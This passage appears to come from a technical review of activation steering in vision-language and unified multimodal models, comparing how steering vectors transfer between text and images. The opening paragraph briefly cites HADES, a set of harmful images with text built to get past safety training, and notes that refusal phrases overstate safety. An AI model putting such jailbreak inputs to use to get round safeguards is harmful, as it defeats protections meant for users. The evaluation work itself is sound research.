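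The refusal rates count replies that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but such replies can still be harmful. On HADES, a set of harmful pictures with text designed to get past a model's safety training, 88.3% of steered InternVL's replies contained a refusal phrase. A separate safety model rated only 79.8% of all replies as safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase but were not rated safe.

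### Moving to a place instead of along a direction

If image and text activations occupy different regions, one can move an activation directly to a chosen region instead of correcting for the gap. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) divided the activations at each of several layers into 8,192 neighbourhoods. They called a neighbourhood text-dominated if at least 80% of its activations came from text tokens, vision-dominated if at least 80% came from image tokens, and mixed otherwise. An AI model labelled a sample of neighbourhoods from the words and image patches that most clearly belonged to them.

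To steer, they moved each chosen token part of the way to a neighbourhood's centre, μ:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

At α = 0.8, the highest strength tested, only a fifth of the original activation remains. Like Activation Transport, the edit has a natural endpoint, so it can't overshoot the target region.

Kachko and colleagues steered image tokens, text tokens or both towards 50 centres of each kind. A judge rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the concept and, on the same scale, on fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, each averaged over eight outputs, so it is low if either rating is low. They kept the score at the best strength for each concept and reported the median over concepts. The results therefore measure how well steering can work after tuning, and a single strength for all concepts would do worse.

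At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, moving image tokens to vision-dominated centres scored 1.31, and moving them to text-dominated centres scored 1.24. Moving text tokens to vision-dominated centres scored 0.92. The ratio of 1.24 to 1.31, about 0.95, doesn't measure cross-modal recovery, because the two kinds of centre stand for different concepts.

Steering clearly works across modalities here, but this doesn't necessarily mean that images and text share directions. None of the 8,192 neighbourhoods at this layer was mixed. The method moves an image token's activation across the modality gap to a text-dominated centre, where the model normally represents words, and the later layers can then process it as they would a word.

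A comparison in the same study supports this reading. Kachko and colleagues also computed a difference of means from sentences about each concept and added it to the image tokens. This scored only 0.09 for vision-dominated concepts at layer 8, even with the best of 14 strengths in either direction. The text-derived direction failed on image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, much as the class-name directions had in LLaVA-Next. Adding a text direction leaves most of an image token's image-specific part in place, whereas moving the token to a centre replaces that part.

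The test was also easier than replacing an object in a photo, because the steered image tokens came from a plain grey picture with nothing in it to compete with the new concept.

Judging by the neighbourhoods, the overlap between the modalities also seems to depend on the model. LLaVA-1.5 had no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL the number fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128 at layer 27, probably because this model adds image information in several early layers. Human raters ranked the methods in the same order on a small sample of 80 outputs, with median scores of 1.64 for this kind of steering, 1.43 for prompting and 0.30 for the difference of means.

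### Amplifying a few attention heads

All the edits described so far change a layer's whole activation. Attention heads, which are small parts of a layer, copy information from some token positions to others. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) steered only the heads that influence answers about left and right, above and below, or in front and behind.

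To find them, they made pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, so that the same question has opposite answers. They ran the model on one picture, copied in a single head's output from the run on the other picture, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other picture's answer. About 1% of the heads in the language model accounted for most of the behaviour. They then steered those heads with

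h′ = h + α((h − μ)·v)v

Here h is one head's output, μ is its average output, and v is a difference of means between opposite answers, scaled to length one. Both μ and v are computed separately for image and text tokens. The rule differs from the first refusal rule only in subtracting an average before measuring the component. This is the same correction as re-centring, though the two studies applied it to different tasks.

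Accuracy on directional relations rose by an average of 7.9 points in Gemma3-4B, 6.5 in Ministral3-3B and 1.4 in InternVL3.5-4B. Stöhr and colleagues report no loss on three general sets of questions about pictures, and larger gains than from adding a fixed vector. The size of the gain may depend on how a model's computation is divided among its attention heads, though three models are too few to establish this. Gemma3-4B has 272 heads in its language model and InternVL3.5-4B has 1,152, and single heads had much more influence in Gemma.

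The formula helps explain why steering does little harm elsewhere: the edit is close to zero when a head's output is near its average, as it may be for a question that has nothing to do with position. Steering can help when the correct signal is present but too weak. But it will make some confident mistakes worse, because if a head leans towards "left" when the answer is "right", the same formula pushes it further towards "left".

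### Information that a probe can read but steering can't use

Stöhr and colleagues searched for influential heads instead of relying on probes, because a probe can detect a concept in a part of the model that has no effect on the answer.

Rajaram and colleagues trained linear probes throughout LLaVA-Next's language model to identify a picture's ImageNet class, and the probes did about as well as those trained on dedicated image encoders. But the model's answers stayed coherent when they set all the image tokens to zero at any single layer after layer 12, apparently because the model had already copied the relevant information into the text tokens. A direction in the late image tokens would still identify the picture, but adding it to those tokens should change the answers little at any strength.

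Their measure leaves some doubt, because a fluent description of the wrong object would also count as coherent. But the steering results support the same conclusion, since vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. This also explains why studies disagree about the best depth for steering. Rajaram and colleagues edited image tokens and found that early layers worked best, while Deng and colleagues took their vectors from the last token and found that some concepts respond best near the output.

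A direction can also change the words a model uses without changing how it solves a problem. Deng and colleagues compared geometry diagrams with and without the extra lines that help solve the problem, and used the difference as a steering vector. The vector raised the scores of words such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not those of "connect" and "extend", which describe drawing a line. Accuracy barely changed, with a gain of 1.6 points in the best-performing model, and no model tried to draw an extra line in more than 15.3% of its answers.

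## Unified models: moving a direction between text and image generation

Vision-language models don't generate images, so a unified multimodal model, which generates both text and images with the same weights, allows a closer comparison of steering across the two. An experimenter can extract a steering vector from sentences and add it at layer 16, first during text generation and then during image generation. The concept and steering formula also stay the same, so only the kind of token changes.

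Zeng and colleagues made this comparison in UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). In each model, a separate decoder turns the image tokens into a picture. The models differ most in what their image tokens represent. UniAR's come from an encoder aligned with language, so they carry information about what the picture shows. Those of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from training to reconstruct pixels.

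### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered eight concepts, each with two opposite poles. Four occur naturally in both words and pictures: emotion (sad to happy), age (young to old), cleanness (clean to dirty) and chaos (peaceful to chaotic). The other four are more visual: size, depth (far to near), left-right position and colour (blue to red).

For each concept, Zeng and colleagues computed two difference-of-means vectors at every layer, one from 100 pairs of sentences and one from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They then steered a block of neighbouring layers about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the way through the model, using each layer's own vector.

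They tested the vectors on 20 neutral scenes per concept. For images, the model drew the scene from a full description. For text, it had to describe a day in the city and mention the scene's subject, such as a traffic cone. They chose this open-ended prompt because others had left little room for steering to change the text, so the text task somewhat favours steering.

An AI judge compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without knowing which was which. It selected the output that showed more of a randomly chosen pole, or declared a tie. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate (kappa = 0.62), based on 320 pairs that three people each reviewed.

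The average score at each steering strength gives the response curve. The area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, summarises how well a vector steers over its whole usable range. For images, cross-modal recovery is then

recovery = area for the text-derived vector / area for the image-derived vector

For example, if the areas were 0.6 and 0.8, recovery would be 0.75, meaning the text-derived vector keeps three-quarters of the effect. The formula for text generation is the same, with the two vectors swapped.

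The usable range of α depends on whether the vector came from text or images. For steering images, text-derived vectors needed a range 1.5 times as wide as image-derived vectors did in UniAR, 3 times in Liquid and 3.3 times in Emu3.5. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the two vectors work equally well over their own ranges, but their effects at the same α could be very different.

### Which concepts transfer

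The table gives the recovery for each concept, averaged over the three models and three layer ranges. The concepts that transferred best into text come first.

| Concept | Text-derived vector steering images | Image-derived vector steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
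| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left-right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Most concepts transferred in both directions, but text-derived vectors usually kept more of their effect. Zeng and colleagues report overall means of 1.04 for text-derived vectors steering images and 0.68 for image-derived vectors steering text. The means cover nine combinations of model and layer range, but exclude cases where even the same-modality vector barely worked. Left-right is missing from most combinations for this reason, so its failure hardly affects the means. Giving all eight concepts equal weight lowers the means to 0.94 and 0.62.

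The left-right direction may have failed partly because of the method. To build the image-derived vector, Zeng and colleagues averaged activations over the whole picture, which discards much of the information about where an object is. They also added the same vector to every image token, so the edit didn't single out either side. Even so, the image-derived vector was moderately successful at moving objects in UniAR's pictures, while the text-derived vector, built from pairs such as "a flower is on the left" and "a flower is on the right", was not.

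Size is the most lopsided concept, and its score of 1.12 for images may be too high. When Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR with image-derived vectors, its pictures moved towards the intended pole on DreamSim, the image-similarity measure, for every concept except left-right. With text-derived vectors, the pictures did not move towards the intended pole for size either, although the judge's scores implied a recovery of 0.61 to 0.81 for size in UniAR. The judge and DreamSim may detect different changes, since an object can look larger without the whole picture closely resembling the reference.

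### Why recovery can exceed 1

A recovery above 1 may mean that a concept transfers unusually well or that the same-modality vector is weak. In the invented example, the text-derived vector had an area of 0.6 and the image-derived vector had an area of 0.8. If the image-derived vector had reached only 0.4, recovery would have been 1.5, with no change in the text-derived vector.

Something like this seems to have happened in Emu3.5 and Liquid. At middle layers, image-derived vectors had an average area of 0.83 in UniAR's pictures but only 0.44 in Emu3.5's and 0.43 in Liquid's. The next table gives the average recovery for each model.

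| Model | Steering images: early / middle / late layers | Steering text: early / middle / late layers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.82 / 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.74 / 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | 1.15 / 1.23 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.59 / 0.87 |
| Liquid | 1.07 / 1.29 / 1.24 | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.91 |

Multiplying the middle-layer recovery for images by the area for image-derived vectors gives a rough estimate of how well the text-derived vectors worked in absolute terms. The estimates are about 0.70 for UniAR, 0.54 for Emu3.5 and 0.55 for Liquid. They are rough because an average of ratios isn't the ratio of the averages. Text-derived vectors probably worked best in UniAR, even though it has the lowest recovery of the three.

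Unstable vectors explain some of the weakness. When Zeng and colleagues computed each vector from random halves of the pairs, the two versions usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. The exceptions were the image-derived vectors for emotion and left-right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, at 0.45 to 0.84. Instability doesn't explain the result for age, whose image-derived vectors were stable but steered images less well than the text-derived ones. Measured with DreamSim, age also moved mainly with the text-derived vector in Emu3.5 and Liquid. The image-derived vectors may represent the pixel patterns of old and young faces but have little influence on the age of a new face.

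Broken pictures may also distort the ratios. A garbled picture can look more chaotic than an intact one, whether the experimenter steered towards chaos or peace. A judge who always chose the garbled picture as the more chaotic would be right for half of the steering strengths, even if the vector had nothing to do with chaos. This can't have inflated every concept's ratio by much, because the left-right concept scored almost nothing over ranges that also included broken pictures.

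The same caution applies to steering text. In Emu3.5's late layers, the image-derived vectors for emotion and colour had recoveries of 1.59 and 1.81, so the text-derived vectors may be weak there.

UniAR's vectors transfer almost equally well in both directions if we exclude left-right, which counts in only one. Average recovery over the other seven concepts and all three layer ranges is 0.89 for images and 0.84 for text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text-derived vectors transfer much better than image-derived ones except at late layers. UniAR's language-aligned image tokens may explain the difference, and Zeng and colleagues also suspect the image encoders, but the models also differ in size and training.

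UniAR may also be an unusually favourable case. Zeng and colleagues first tried several other unified models, some of which generated images too poor to be useful. They chose UniAR after quick tests in which even concepts that had failed in earlier models, such as depth, looked promising. That was a reasonable way to choose a model, but it makes UniAR's recovery a poor estimate for unified models in general.

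### Text breaks down sooner than pictures

In the judge's scores, the response curves for text and images also differed in shape. Averaged over the three models at middle layers, the effect on text peaked at about 40% of the usable range and then fell, while the effect on images rose and levelled off, reaching more than 90% of its maximum by about 60% of the range.

The side effects followed a similar pattern. Steering strongly enough for a nearly complete effect reduced text fluency by about a quarter and image coherence by about a tenth, compared with unsteered output. For text, this was the strength at which the effect peaked, and fluency collapsed at higher strengths. For images, it was 60% of the range, and coherence continued to decline gently beyond that.

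The same judge model produced these percentages, but its instructions were more lenient for images. The instructions made "intact" the expected verdict for a typical generated picture and had the judge ignore the smooth, synthetic look of AI images. For text, any noticeable awkwardness lowered the score.

The models also always chose the most likely next token for text, which can trap a model in repetition, but sampled from many possible tokens for images. The decoder that turns image tokens into a picture was not steered, and in UniAR it is a diffusion model, which could correct some of the damage. Images may well tolerate steering better than text, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

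The vector's source had less effect on quality. Image-derived and text-derived vectors generally did similar damage, but in Emu3.5 and Liquid, image-derived vectors reduced text fluency more at moderate strengths.

### Concepts that belong to one modality

Happiness and redness have obvious counterparts in words and pictures. Zeng and colleagues also looked for concepts with no obvious counterpart and tested them in UniAR. They judged the results mainly from examples.

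To make a vector for formal language, they used pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Steering with this vector reduced contractions in messages to a friend from 49 to 0 over 20 prompts. When they added the vector to image tokens, people appeared in suits, laundry was neatly stacked and a menu had a plain typeset design. Steering towards colloquial language made the scenes warmer and more cluttered. None of the image prompts mentioned clothes or manners.

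A vector for English versus French, made from translated sentences, changed the language of the answer in text. In pictures, it gave a house a mansard roof, turned breakfast into pastries, and put made-up French-looking words on signs. When the prompt set a scene in East Asia, the scene stayed East Asian at every strength, so the vector seemed to fill in only details the prompt left open. It also made people look more feminine, an unwanted association like the link between "blond" and gender in image generators. A vector for English versus Chinese worked in text but mostly added lettering to pictures.

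The suits and mansard roofs show that these vectors carry associations beyond grammar and vocabulary. Formal language often occurs in descriptions of formal occasions, so the model could have learned to associate the two from text alone. The experiment shows that the same direction can also produce the visual side of that association.

Zeng and colleagues also went from images to text, using a vector for image resolution derived from sharp pictures and pixelated copies of them. Steering text towards low resolution made it short and vague. In one example, the writer sat by a window with a "blurry" view and was no longer sure what they were doing. That answer was 36 words long, compared with 65 without steering. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, gave answers of 57 to 73 words, so the shortening wasn't just a general effect of steering.

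Steering along a camera-height direction, between looking down on a subject and looking up at it, worked well for pictures but had almost no visible effect on text. When the model had to continue "The shot was taken from", steering towards a low camera raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8% and lowered that of "above" from 21.1% to 4.7%. This made "below" the likelier of the two, but some other word was always the most likely continuation. When asked directly whether the shot came from above or below, the model answered "above" at every steering strength.

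Camera height appears to transfer when measured by word probabilities, though not when judged from the finished text alone. Random vectors of the same size barely changed the balance between the two words, which supports the conclusion that it does transfer.

### Separate regions, similar directions

Vectors can transfer even though text and image activations are far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activations for happy pictures and happy sentences are 53 times as far apart as those for happy and sad pictures. The ratio is smaller for other concepts, but even the lowest, for depth, is 7, so the activations are grouped mainly by modality.

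Two invented dimensions are enough to show why this needn't prevent transfer:

| | Happy | Sad | Happy minus sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Pictures | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (0, 2) |

The happy picture is 20 units from the happy sentence and only 2 from the sad picture. The image and text steering vectors are still identical, because the first coordinate, which represents the modality, cancels in the subtraction.

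In practice, text-derived and image-derived vectors match only partly. In UniAR's middle layers, their cosine similarity was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion, 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos. Even 0.14 is far above chance, since the similarity of random directions in a space this large rarely exceeds 0.03. Size, depth and left-right were at or near chance. In the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, only colour exceeded 0.1. Similarity is only loosely related to how well the vectors transfer. Depth, for example, transferred well in UniAR despite a cosine similarity of only 0.03.

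Different vectors can have similar effects, because an experimenter can compensate for a small useful component by raising α. In one of Zeng and colleagues' control experiments, for example, averaging a text-derived vector with a random vector of the same length lowered its area under the curve only from 0.56 to 0.50. A high recovery therefore doesn't show that a model uses a single direction per concept for both writing and drawing.

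Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Narrow Gate* that text and image activations are even further apart in models trained from scratch on both than in models adapted from a language model. *TorchUMM* (2026) compares matching and mismatched pairs of text and image activations, and warns that a unified architecture doesn't guarantee an aligned representation. Both papers concern the positions of activations. They are compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result because steering by adding a fixed vector depends on the differences between activations. D'Incà and colleagues' refusal method did need a correction for the modality gap, because it set the size of each edit according to the activation's position.

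The gap can't explain why some text-derived vectors failed on image tokens in LLaVA, the vision-language model that Rajaram et al. and Kachko et al. steered. Those experiments changed image tokens that the model was reading, whereas the experiments here changed tokens that the model was generating. LLaVA also began as a text-only language model and never learned to produce images.

### Does transfer work in only one direction?

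An earlier study, *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* by Yu Wang and Sharon Li (2026), found less symmetrical transfer. According to Zeng and colleagues, text-derived vectors transferred well to image generation, but image-derived vectors had little effect on text. The study mainly used BAGEL, a unified model with a different design, and also found limited transfer in models that generate images token by token. Three differences in Zeng and colleagues' account could explain the disagreement: the architecture, the source of the vectors and the text task.

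BAGEL shares much less of its network between writing and drawing. ByteDance Seed, which built it, reports that it has 14 billion parameters, with 7 billion active at a time. *UniSpace* (2026) explains that one part of BAGEL handles understanding, using tokens from an image encoder that captures meaning, and another handles generation, using a compressed form of the image designed for reconstructing it. The two parts exchange information through shared attention. BAGEL also writes by predicting tokens but draws by diffusion.

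Separate weights could make a vector from one part of a model meaningless in the other, but that should hinder transfer in both directions, so separate weights alone can't explain why text-derived vectors still worked on images. Emu3.5 and Liquid share their weights and show the same imbalance in their early and middle layers. Like BAGEL, both generate images using a representation built for reconstruction. UniAR's image tokens carry more meaning, and its transfer is nearly symmetrical. The type of image representation therefore fits the results better than weight sharing does, though four models are too few to establish it as the cause.

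Other kinds of edit may depend more on the architecture. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new facts edited into a unified model through text also appear in its pictures. They mostly did not, because the connection between the language part and the drawing part filtered out much of the change. In the worst-affected models, the accuracy of the pictures nearly tripled when the model reasoned in writing before drawing. A steering vector added directly to the image tokens doesn't have to pass through that connection, so it could change the picture even when an edited fact doesn't.

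The image vectors also came from different sources. Zeng and colleagues used pairs of pictures edited to differ only in the concept, whereas Wang and Li derived both their image and text vectors from short text inputs. If a model draws one picture from "happy" and another from "sad", the two may also differ in pose, lighting and background. Some of those differences would remain in the vector and could weaken its effect on text. The same problem should affect steering within images, so comparing the vector's effects on images and text would help test this explanation.

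The text tasks could produce different results even with identical vectors. Wang and Li asked questions with a fixed set of answers, while Zeng and colleagues let the model write freely and checked whether the text had moved towards a pole. A small change in probabilities has many chances to alter a word in free text, but it affects the answer to a fixed-choice question only if it changes the model's choice. Even the camera-height vector, which reversed the odds between "below" and "above" in one prompt, never changed the model's answer to a direct question.

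One could separate these explanations by running Zeng and colleagues' picture pairs and free-writing prompts on BAGEL, then changing one part of the design at a time. They experimented with both BAGEL and UniAR, but BAGEL's use of diffusion added a lot of complexity, and they weren't sure the model was unified enough for their question.

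## Does reliability in one modality predict reliability in another?

Reliability could carry over from text to images in several ways. A concept that is easy to steer in text might also be easy to steer in images, using a separate vector for each modality. A single vector might work in both modalities. The measurements that predict whether steering will succeed in text might also predict it in images. Any of these would be useful, because pairs of images that differ in only one respect are much harder to make than such pairs of sentences.

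### Are the same concepts easy in both?

The obvious test is to rank concepts by how well text-derived vectors steer text and by how well image-derived vectors steer images, then correlate the two rankings. Zeng and colleagues ran the necessary experiments on three unified models, but they published the results for each concept as curves, not numbers, and did not report this correlation. They released their judge's scores, so someone else could calculate it.

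Their table of cross-modal recovery allows a cruder comparison. It leaves a cell blank where the same-modality vector barely works (an area under the response curve below 0.2), because dividing by such a small number would be meaningless. The blanks therefore show where ordinary steering failed. Out of 72 combinations of concept, model and layer range, it failed in text in nine and in images in eight. The left-right concept accounts for seven failures in each:

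| Left-right, nine combinations | Worked in images | Failed in images |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in text | 0 | 2 |
| Failed in text | 2 | 5 |

Left-right is therefore hard in both modalities. Zeng and colleagues expected this because image generators and VLMs are known to struggle with spatial relations. No other concept failed in both modalities. Emu3.5 failed on chaos in images, and Liquid failed on colour in text at two layer ranges. These three failures are too few to show whether concepts that are hard in one modality tend to be hard in the other.

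Liquid's text-derived colour vector hardly affected its text, yet on images it had 77% and 96% of the effect of the image-derived vector at the same layers. The text task may explain the colour failures. A picture of a parked car has to show the car in some colour, but a story about a day in the city doesn't have to mention colour. A concept can therefore seem unreliable in text just because the prompt doesn't call for it.

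Deng and colleagues found that emotions and physical objects were the two easiest categories to steer in all six VLMs, with emotions first in five. Image-derived emotion vectors also worked well on text in the unified models, where they kept 95% of the effect of text-derived ones. The figure for chaos, which runs from peaceful to chaotic, was 70%, and Deng and colleagues likewise had little success with abstract concepts such as peace. Because VLMs only write text, this agreement is limited to image-derived vectors steering text and doesn't show which concepts are easy to steer in generated images. The VLM ranking also changed with the measure, as visual styles moved ahead of objects when Deng and colleagues scored similarity in meaning instead of success.

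Experiments on spatial concepts can be hard to compare even when the concepts have similar names. Gan and colleagues used steering to improve VLMs' answers about spatial relations more than their counting, whereas in the unified models steering worked worst for left-right. But Gan and colleagues' vector was meant to make a model attend to positions, while the left-right vector was meant to push things to one side.

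The ranking can also change with layer depth. Kachko and colleagues compared targets that mostly represent images with targets that mostly represent text, in two VLMs and with three choices of which tokens to steer. The image targets worked better in five of the six comparisons in early layers, while the text targets worked better in five of the six in middle layers.

### Do similar vectors transfer better?

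If a model represents a concept in the same direction for text and images, a vector from one should work on the other. Zeng and colleagues tested this by correlating the cosine similarity between each concept's text and image vectors with the concept's average recovery across both directions of transfer. The rank correlation was 0.38 over 63 points (seven concepts, three models and three layer ranges, excluding left-right), but it varied widely between models and directions of transfer. The last column of the table uses the transferred vector's area under the curve instead of recovery.

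| Model and transfer | Similarity and recovery | Similarity and area |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text-derived on images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, image-derived on text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5, text-derived on images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, image-derived on text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text-derived on images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, image-derived on text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that in each model, recovery correlates with similarity in the modality where same-modality steering is strongest. The denominator used to calculate recovery is more reliable in that modality. The last column supports this explanation for images, since both negative correlations become positive without the division.

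For text, however, the correlations in Emu3.5 and Liquid shrink without the division, so they may be largely due to the denominator. Colour is probably the cause. Its two vectors are the most similar pair in both models, but its text-derived vector has a weak effect on text in Liquid, and probably in Emu3.5's late layers, and this small denominator inflates its recovery. Liquid's correlation of 0.69 uses all 21 points, so it must include the two colour results that were too weak for the recovery table.

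That leaves one strong result, for text-derived vectors on UniAR's images. Its middle layers show the pattern:

| Concept | Similarity of the two vectors | Recovery, images | Recovery, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
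| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Recovery in images roughly follows similarity, but recovery in text doesn't. The evidence is also weaker than 21 independent points would provide, because the points come from the same seven concepts at three depths. With seven independent points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.76 falls just short.

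Some simple algebra suggests why similarity is a poor guide to recovery. Suppose one direction controls the concept in both modalities. The text-derived vector has a component a along it, the image-derived vector has a component b, and the rest of each vector is unrelated to the other. If both vectors have length one and the effect is proportional to the useful component, then at equal strength:

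similarity = ab, recovery in images = a/b, recovery in text = b/a

Similarity depends on the product of the two components, and recovery depends on their ratio. If a and b are both 0.17, similarity is only 0.03, but recovery is 1 in both directions. This could be what happens with depth. Because neither component can exceed 1, a high similarity limits how far recovery can be from 1. A similarity of 0.60 means both components are at least 0.60, so recovery should lie between 0.60 and 1.67. Colour's recovery of 0.47 in text falls outside that range, so the model is too simple, at least for colour.

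### Why success in one direction seems to predict failure in the other

The same algebra makes the two recoveries reciprocals, so a concept with high recovery in images would have low recovery in text. The published averages seem to show this. Ranking the eight concepts by their average recovery in each direction gives a correlation of about −0.2, or about −0.8 without left-right. (Zeng and colleagues don't report these correlations, but they follow from their table.)

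It would be wrong to conclude that concepts which transfer well into images transfer badly into text. Here are two invented concepts that differ only in the quality of the image-derived vector:

| Invented example | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-derived vector on text | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Text-derived vector on images | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Image-derived vector on images | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Image-derived vector on text | 0.6 | 0.3 |
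| Recovery in images | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recovery in text | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both vectors keep their full effect in the other modality, but concept B's image-derived vector is weak in both modalities, which raises one ratio and lowers the other. If concepts differed only in this way, the rank correlation would be −1.

Age looks like a real example of concept B, with average recoveries of 1.45 in images and 0.60 in text. The results for individual models also fit this explanation. At middle layers, excluding left-right, the correlation between image and text recovery is about +0.3 in UniAR, which has strong image-derived vectors, and about −0.3 in Emu3.5 and −0.6 in Liquid, which have weak ones. Each correlation is based on only six or seven concepts, so any of them could be due to chance.

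Multiplying the two recoveries cancels out the weakness of either vector (2.0 × 0.5 = 1 for concept B). The square root of the product puts the result back on the usual scale. For the published averages, this gives:

| Concept | Combined recovery |
|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 |
| Age | 0.93 |
| Colour | 0.92 |
| Depth | 0.87 |
| Chaos | 0.86 |
| Cleanness | 0.82 |
| Size | 0.60 |
| Left-right | 0.03 |

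These figures are rough because they combine averages of ratios. The left-right figure is the roughest, since its image average comes only from UniAR and its text average only from the other two models. Still, the figures for six of the eight concepts are close together, and age is no longer unusual.

### Can training data forecast success in images?

In text, steering works more reliably when the individual training differences agree and when the positive and negative activations separate cleanly. The evidence for this now goes well beyond the Llama 2 model that Braun and colleagues used. The experiments in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* covered 38 multiple-choice datasets and six newer language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

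SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

Here μ is the difference of means. Across datasets and layers, this ratio (SNR) had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model. Agreement among the differences correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. With differences between datasets removed, the overall correlation for SNR was still 0.74, so SNR may help in choosing a layer as well as a behaviour.

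They also built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, so a low SNR may mean that the vector is poorly aligned with the concept.

None of these formulas requires text data. But no published study seems to have computed agreement or separation from images and tested whether they predict steering success in classifiers, image generators or VLMs. Deng and colleagues suggest that emotions are easy to steer because their activations are highly separable, but they infer the separability from the success itself, so their result doesn't test whether separability predicts steering success.

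The nearest evidence from image generation comes from Butt and colleagues, who compared straight and curved paths in FLUX. For each concept, they measured the cosine similarity between the shift each path predicted and the shift that occurred when they changed the prompt. The average was 0.37 for the straight line and 0.55 for the curve. For hair curliness, where the path bent most, the straight line scored 0.20 and the curve 0.88. They report that concepts with bent paths also gained most from curved steering. This fits the idea that straight-line steering fails when a single direction is a poor match for the real changes. But they averaged over many pictures before comparing directions, so the result is weak evidence of whether individual pictures agree. They also give no correlation between this measure and steering success.

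### Stable vectors can still fail

Stability is related to agreement, and nearly all of Zeng and colleagues' vectors were stable when recomputed from random halves of the training pairs. But this is an easy test to pass, because averaging removes most of the disagreement between pairs. Let N be the variance of the individual differences divided by the squared length of their average. If the pairs are independent and each half has n of them, then approximately:

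similarity between halves = 1 / (1 + N/n)

similarity of one pair's difference to the average = 1 / √(1 + N)

Most of the vectors reached a similarity of 0.91 between halves, but with 50 pairs in each half, that corresponds to only about 0.41 for a single pair. The lowest similarity, 0.45, corresponds to about 0.13. Braun and colleagues found that repeated versions of a vector, each built from 200 to 500 training examples, had a similarity above 0.99, yet steering still moved about a third of inputs the wrong way. Braun later found that the way a vector converges as examples are added does reflect steerability, so the number of examples it needs to converge may be more informative than its final stability.

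In the unified models, a vector's stability predicted its steering success poorly. The text-derived left-right vectors were all stable, but they failed to steer text in seven of the nine combinations of model and layer range. The image-derived emotion vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid were among the few unstable ones, but they transferred relatively well. In Emu3.5's middle layers, the image-derived emotion vector had a recovery of 1.02 in text, the highest of any concept.

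The instability may come partly from how Zeng and colleagues built the vectors. For emotion, they told the editing model to change only the facial expression, but then averaged over every image token, most of which show something else. UniAR's vectors stayed stable with the same pictures and averaging, so the type of image token probably matters too.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would need a model that generates both text and images, and many more than eight concepts. With eight, only a rank correlation above about 0.74 is statistically significant. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 30. The experimenters should choose the concepts before seeing any steering results and include some they expect to fail. The prompts should give each concept an equal chance of appearing in text and in images, to avoid the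 problem with colour in Liquid.

Researchers comparing the two modalities should set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's norm and test the same wide range of fractions in both. UniAR's text tolerated about ten times as much steering as its images did, at nearly equal norms, so any single fraction would be too weak for text or too strong for images. If researchers also measured output quality at every strength, they could compare the modalities at strengths that damage quality equally.

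Experimenters have to score success for each input and count reversals separately. Zeng and colleagues' scoring treats ties and wrong picks alike, so a score of 0.6 could mean that 40% of inputs didn't change or that 40% moved the wrong way. Image generation also involves random sampling, so experimenters would need several pictures per prompt to tell an anti-steerable input from a chance reversal.

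Random vectors of the same length should go through the whole procedure for every concept, because the score expected from damage alone will differ between concepts. Broken pictures, for example, can look chaotic. Subtracting that score would also make weak same-modality vectors easier to spot before they distort the ratios.

Experimenters should compute agreement, separation and SNR from the training pairs before steering. Raw values may not be comparable between modalities, because averaging over hundreds of image tokens removes noise that remains in a single text token. It would be fairer to test whether the measures rank concepts correctly within each modality, and then whether a rule fitted on text can predict the ranking in images.

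The correlation between text and image success should also be judged against a realistic benchmark, such as the 0.77 correlation that Tan and colleagues found between the steerability rankings of two language models. If the text and image rankings within one model agreed about that well, changing the modality would affect the rankings no more than changing the language model did.
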